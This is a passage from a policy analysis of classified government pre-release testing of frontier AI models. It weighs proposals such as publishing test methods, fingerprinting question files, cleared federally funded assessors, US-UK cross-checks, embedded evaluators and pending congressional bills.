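Another objection is that developers can't fix what they aren't told about. But testers can tell them without publishing the results, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both fixed weaknesses that government testers reported privately. The objection therefore applies to hiding results from the developer, and has little force against hiding them from everyone else. The June order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean a full report or nothing. Even if the NSA shared results freely, it would face the same problem NNSA did, because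 most of a company's engineers have no clearance.

The objection about trust is the hardest to answer. If officials test a model in secret and the company then releases it, people may assume that it passed, although the order sets no pass mark. The company could truthfully advertise that the government tested its model, and readers could not find out what the testers concluded.

Critics often compare AI with cars and medicines. The Associated Press points out that American regulators crash cars into walls, analyse the data and share it with the public, and Semafor's columnist notes that nobody approves drugs by secret methods. But crash-test data doesn't help anyone cause a crash, while a good set of questions about nerve agents might help someone make them, so the comparison is a poor argument for publishing the questions. It is a much better argument for publishing the procedure and, in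 most cases, the verdict, which is roughly what car buyers get.

### Publishing some of it

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and bases her compromise on export controls. For decades the US government has published unclassified thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies can tell whether the rules apply to them without learning how officials judge a product. For AI, she wants a public threshold for review and classified red-teaming.

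The comparison isn't exact, because anyone can read a key's length from the product's specification, but a developer has to run a test to find out how capable its model is, and officials want to keep that test secret. De Mooy's alternative is a public screen based on the computing used in training or on some rough measure of capability. This would catch some harmless models and miss a few dangerous ones, especially small models trained on biological data. It would still be better than the current system, in which a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered.

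NNSA's unclassified list of warning signs for nuclear conversations is a different kind of compromise. It helps developers build safeguards, but nobody can use it to check a claim about a model's capabilities.

Governments could also publish their methods while keeping the questions secret. A report would give the number of tasks, the subjects they cover, the token limit, the human baseline and the margin of error, with a few retired questions as examples. This would address most of the complaints about precision and poor elicitation. Readers still couldn't check whether the secret questions were good, or whether the testers had dropped some that gave awkward results without disclosing it.

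Before the test, officials could help guard against dropped questions by publishing a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The code reveals nothing useful about the questions, but a cleared inspector could later use it to confirm that the testers had used exactly that set. The inspector could also re-mark a random sample of answers. If 100 answers contained no marking mistakes, the 3/*n* rule would suggest an error rate below about 3 per cent.

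### Cleared outside assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal from October 2026, Mingyan Liu interprets the June order as letting the Director of the NSA both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it. She objects that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch errors. She suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision.

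These centres are research organisations that universities, nonprofits or companies run for a government sponsor. There are 42, sponsored by 12 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Liu names several that already work on AI and cyber security, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on fees from the developers they would assess.

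Liu admits that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable. Time may be harder to manage than cost, because an assessor who needed ten days would use up a third of the government's 30 days.

The centres named in her plan would be independent of AI companies, but they rely heavily on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that needs its contract renewed would find it awkward to say that its sponsor's benchmark is badly designed. A centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Department of Energy's laboratories, would be a safer choice to check the NSA's work.

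The proposal covers the cyber benchmark but could extend to CBRN tests. Los Alamos and Livermore are themselves federally funded centres, so the likely outside assessor of a nuclear test may have helped write it. The two laboratories have long reviewed each other's weapon designs, and NNSA could have them review each other's AI tests too. Outside checking would be easier in biology and chemistry, since many more qualified people work outside the government and much of the material isn't classified.

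The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* also proposes a new laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department, that would evaluate models and be able to compete with industry for staff. This would help with CAISI's shortage of money and people. It wouldn't protect anyone from an instruction to stop publishing unless Congress wrote a duty to publish into the laboratory's founding law.

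### Checks between countries

A second government can catch the first one's mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. In the earlier example of a release decision, the chance that the model was dangerous fell from 5 to 1.04 per cent after it was cleared by a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. If a second institute's equally good and fully independent test also clears the model, the chance falls to 0.21 per cent. But if half of each institute's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same small token limit, the chance falls only to 0.58 per cent.

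Institutes therefore get more from a cross-check if they design their tests separately and compare results afterwards. The American and British centres have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. Their cross-checks would be less useful if this led them to use the same questions with the same settings.

Britain already supplies much of the public evidence about American models. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. AISI's greater resources may explain the difference. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, a lower ratio than the Associated Press gives, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. CAISI may also have found problems that the companies couldn't or didn't mention, so the cards are only a rough guide to which of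 the two does better work.

The unpublished framework could weaken this check. Conner asks whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI might lose access to models before release, and CAISI has already stopped reporting its own results. British and American testers would then be unable to correct each other until a model was on sale.

Since 1958, a treaty has allowed the United States and Britain to exchange information about nuclear weapon design. British weapons scientists could therefore examine at least some of NNSA's test questions and marking if both governments agreed.

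### Testers who need permission

Outside the European Union, the developer of a private model normally decides which version is tested, when, and how much help the testers get. Testers who expect to need access to the next model have a reason to soften a harsh report on this one, even if the company has never made a threat. Nonprofits that rely on developers for contracts probably feel this pressure more than governments do.

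Secrecy makes the problem worse because readers can't compare a cautious summary with the findings it's based on. If the company and the testers agreed before seeing any results on what the testers would publish, the company couldn't bargain over the wording later, and testers who followed the agreement would have less to fear.

Some companies are experimenting with closer access. In December 2026, thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. They can see training runs and failed experiments that a visitor with a finished model can't. But they depend on the company for basics such as desks and computer accounts, so the arrangement improves their knowledge more than their independence.

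Companies have reason to worry about the testers too. In a comment quoted by Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving officials a say over trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had already had such a dispute with the Pentagon. A developer that expects a hostile evaluation may not submit its model, and if the criteria are secret, one that does submit could not show that officials had treated it unfairly. Liu's other recommendation, that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, would reduce this fear with almost no loss of security.

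### Bills in Congress

Congress could make testing compulsory, so that it no longer depends on developers' permission. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part and hand over material such as model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

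The bill requires developers to take part, but a company whose model did badly could still release it unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. The programme would restore the Department of Energy's standing duty to test, which it lost when Trump rescinded Memorandum 25, and add a right of access that the memorandum never gave it.

The programme's tests would be classified, so the public would still know little about the results. But developers would get a formal report, and the department would have to provide for independent third-party assessments where feasible. This arrangement is better than the June order's for catching errors and fixing models. The programme's main weakness for CBRN is that, unlike Biden's order, it has no lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

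Other bills put more weight on disclosure. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 combines transparency requirements with independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident. This would inform Congress after something had gone wrong, but members would still need another way to learn about a worrying test result before a model's release.
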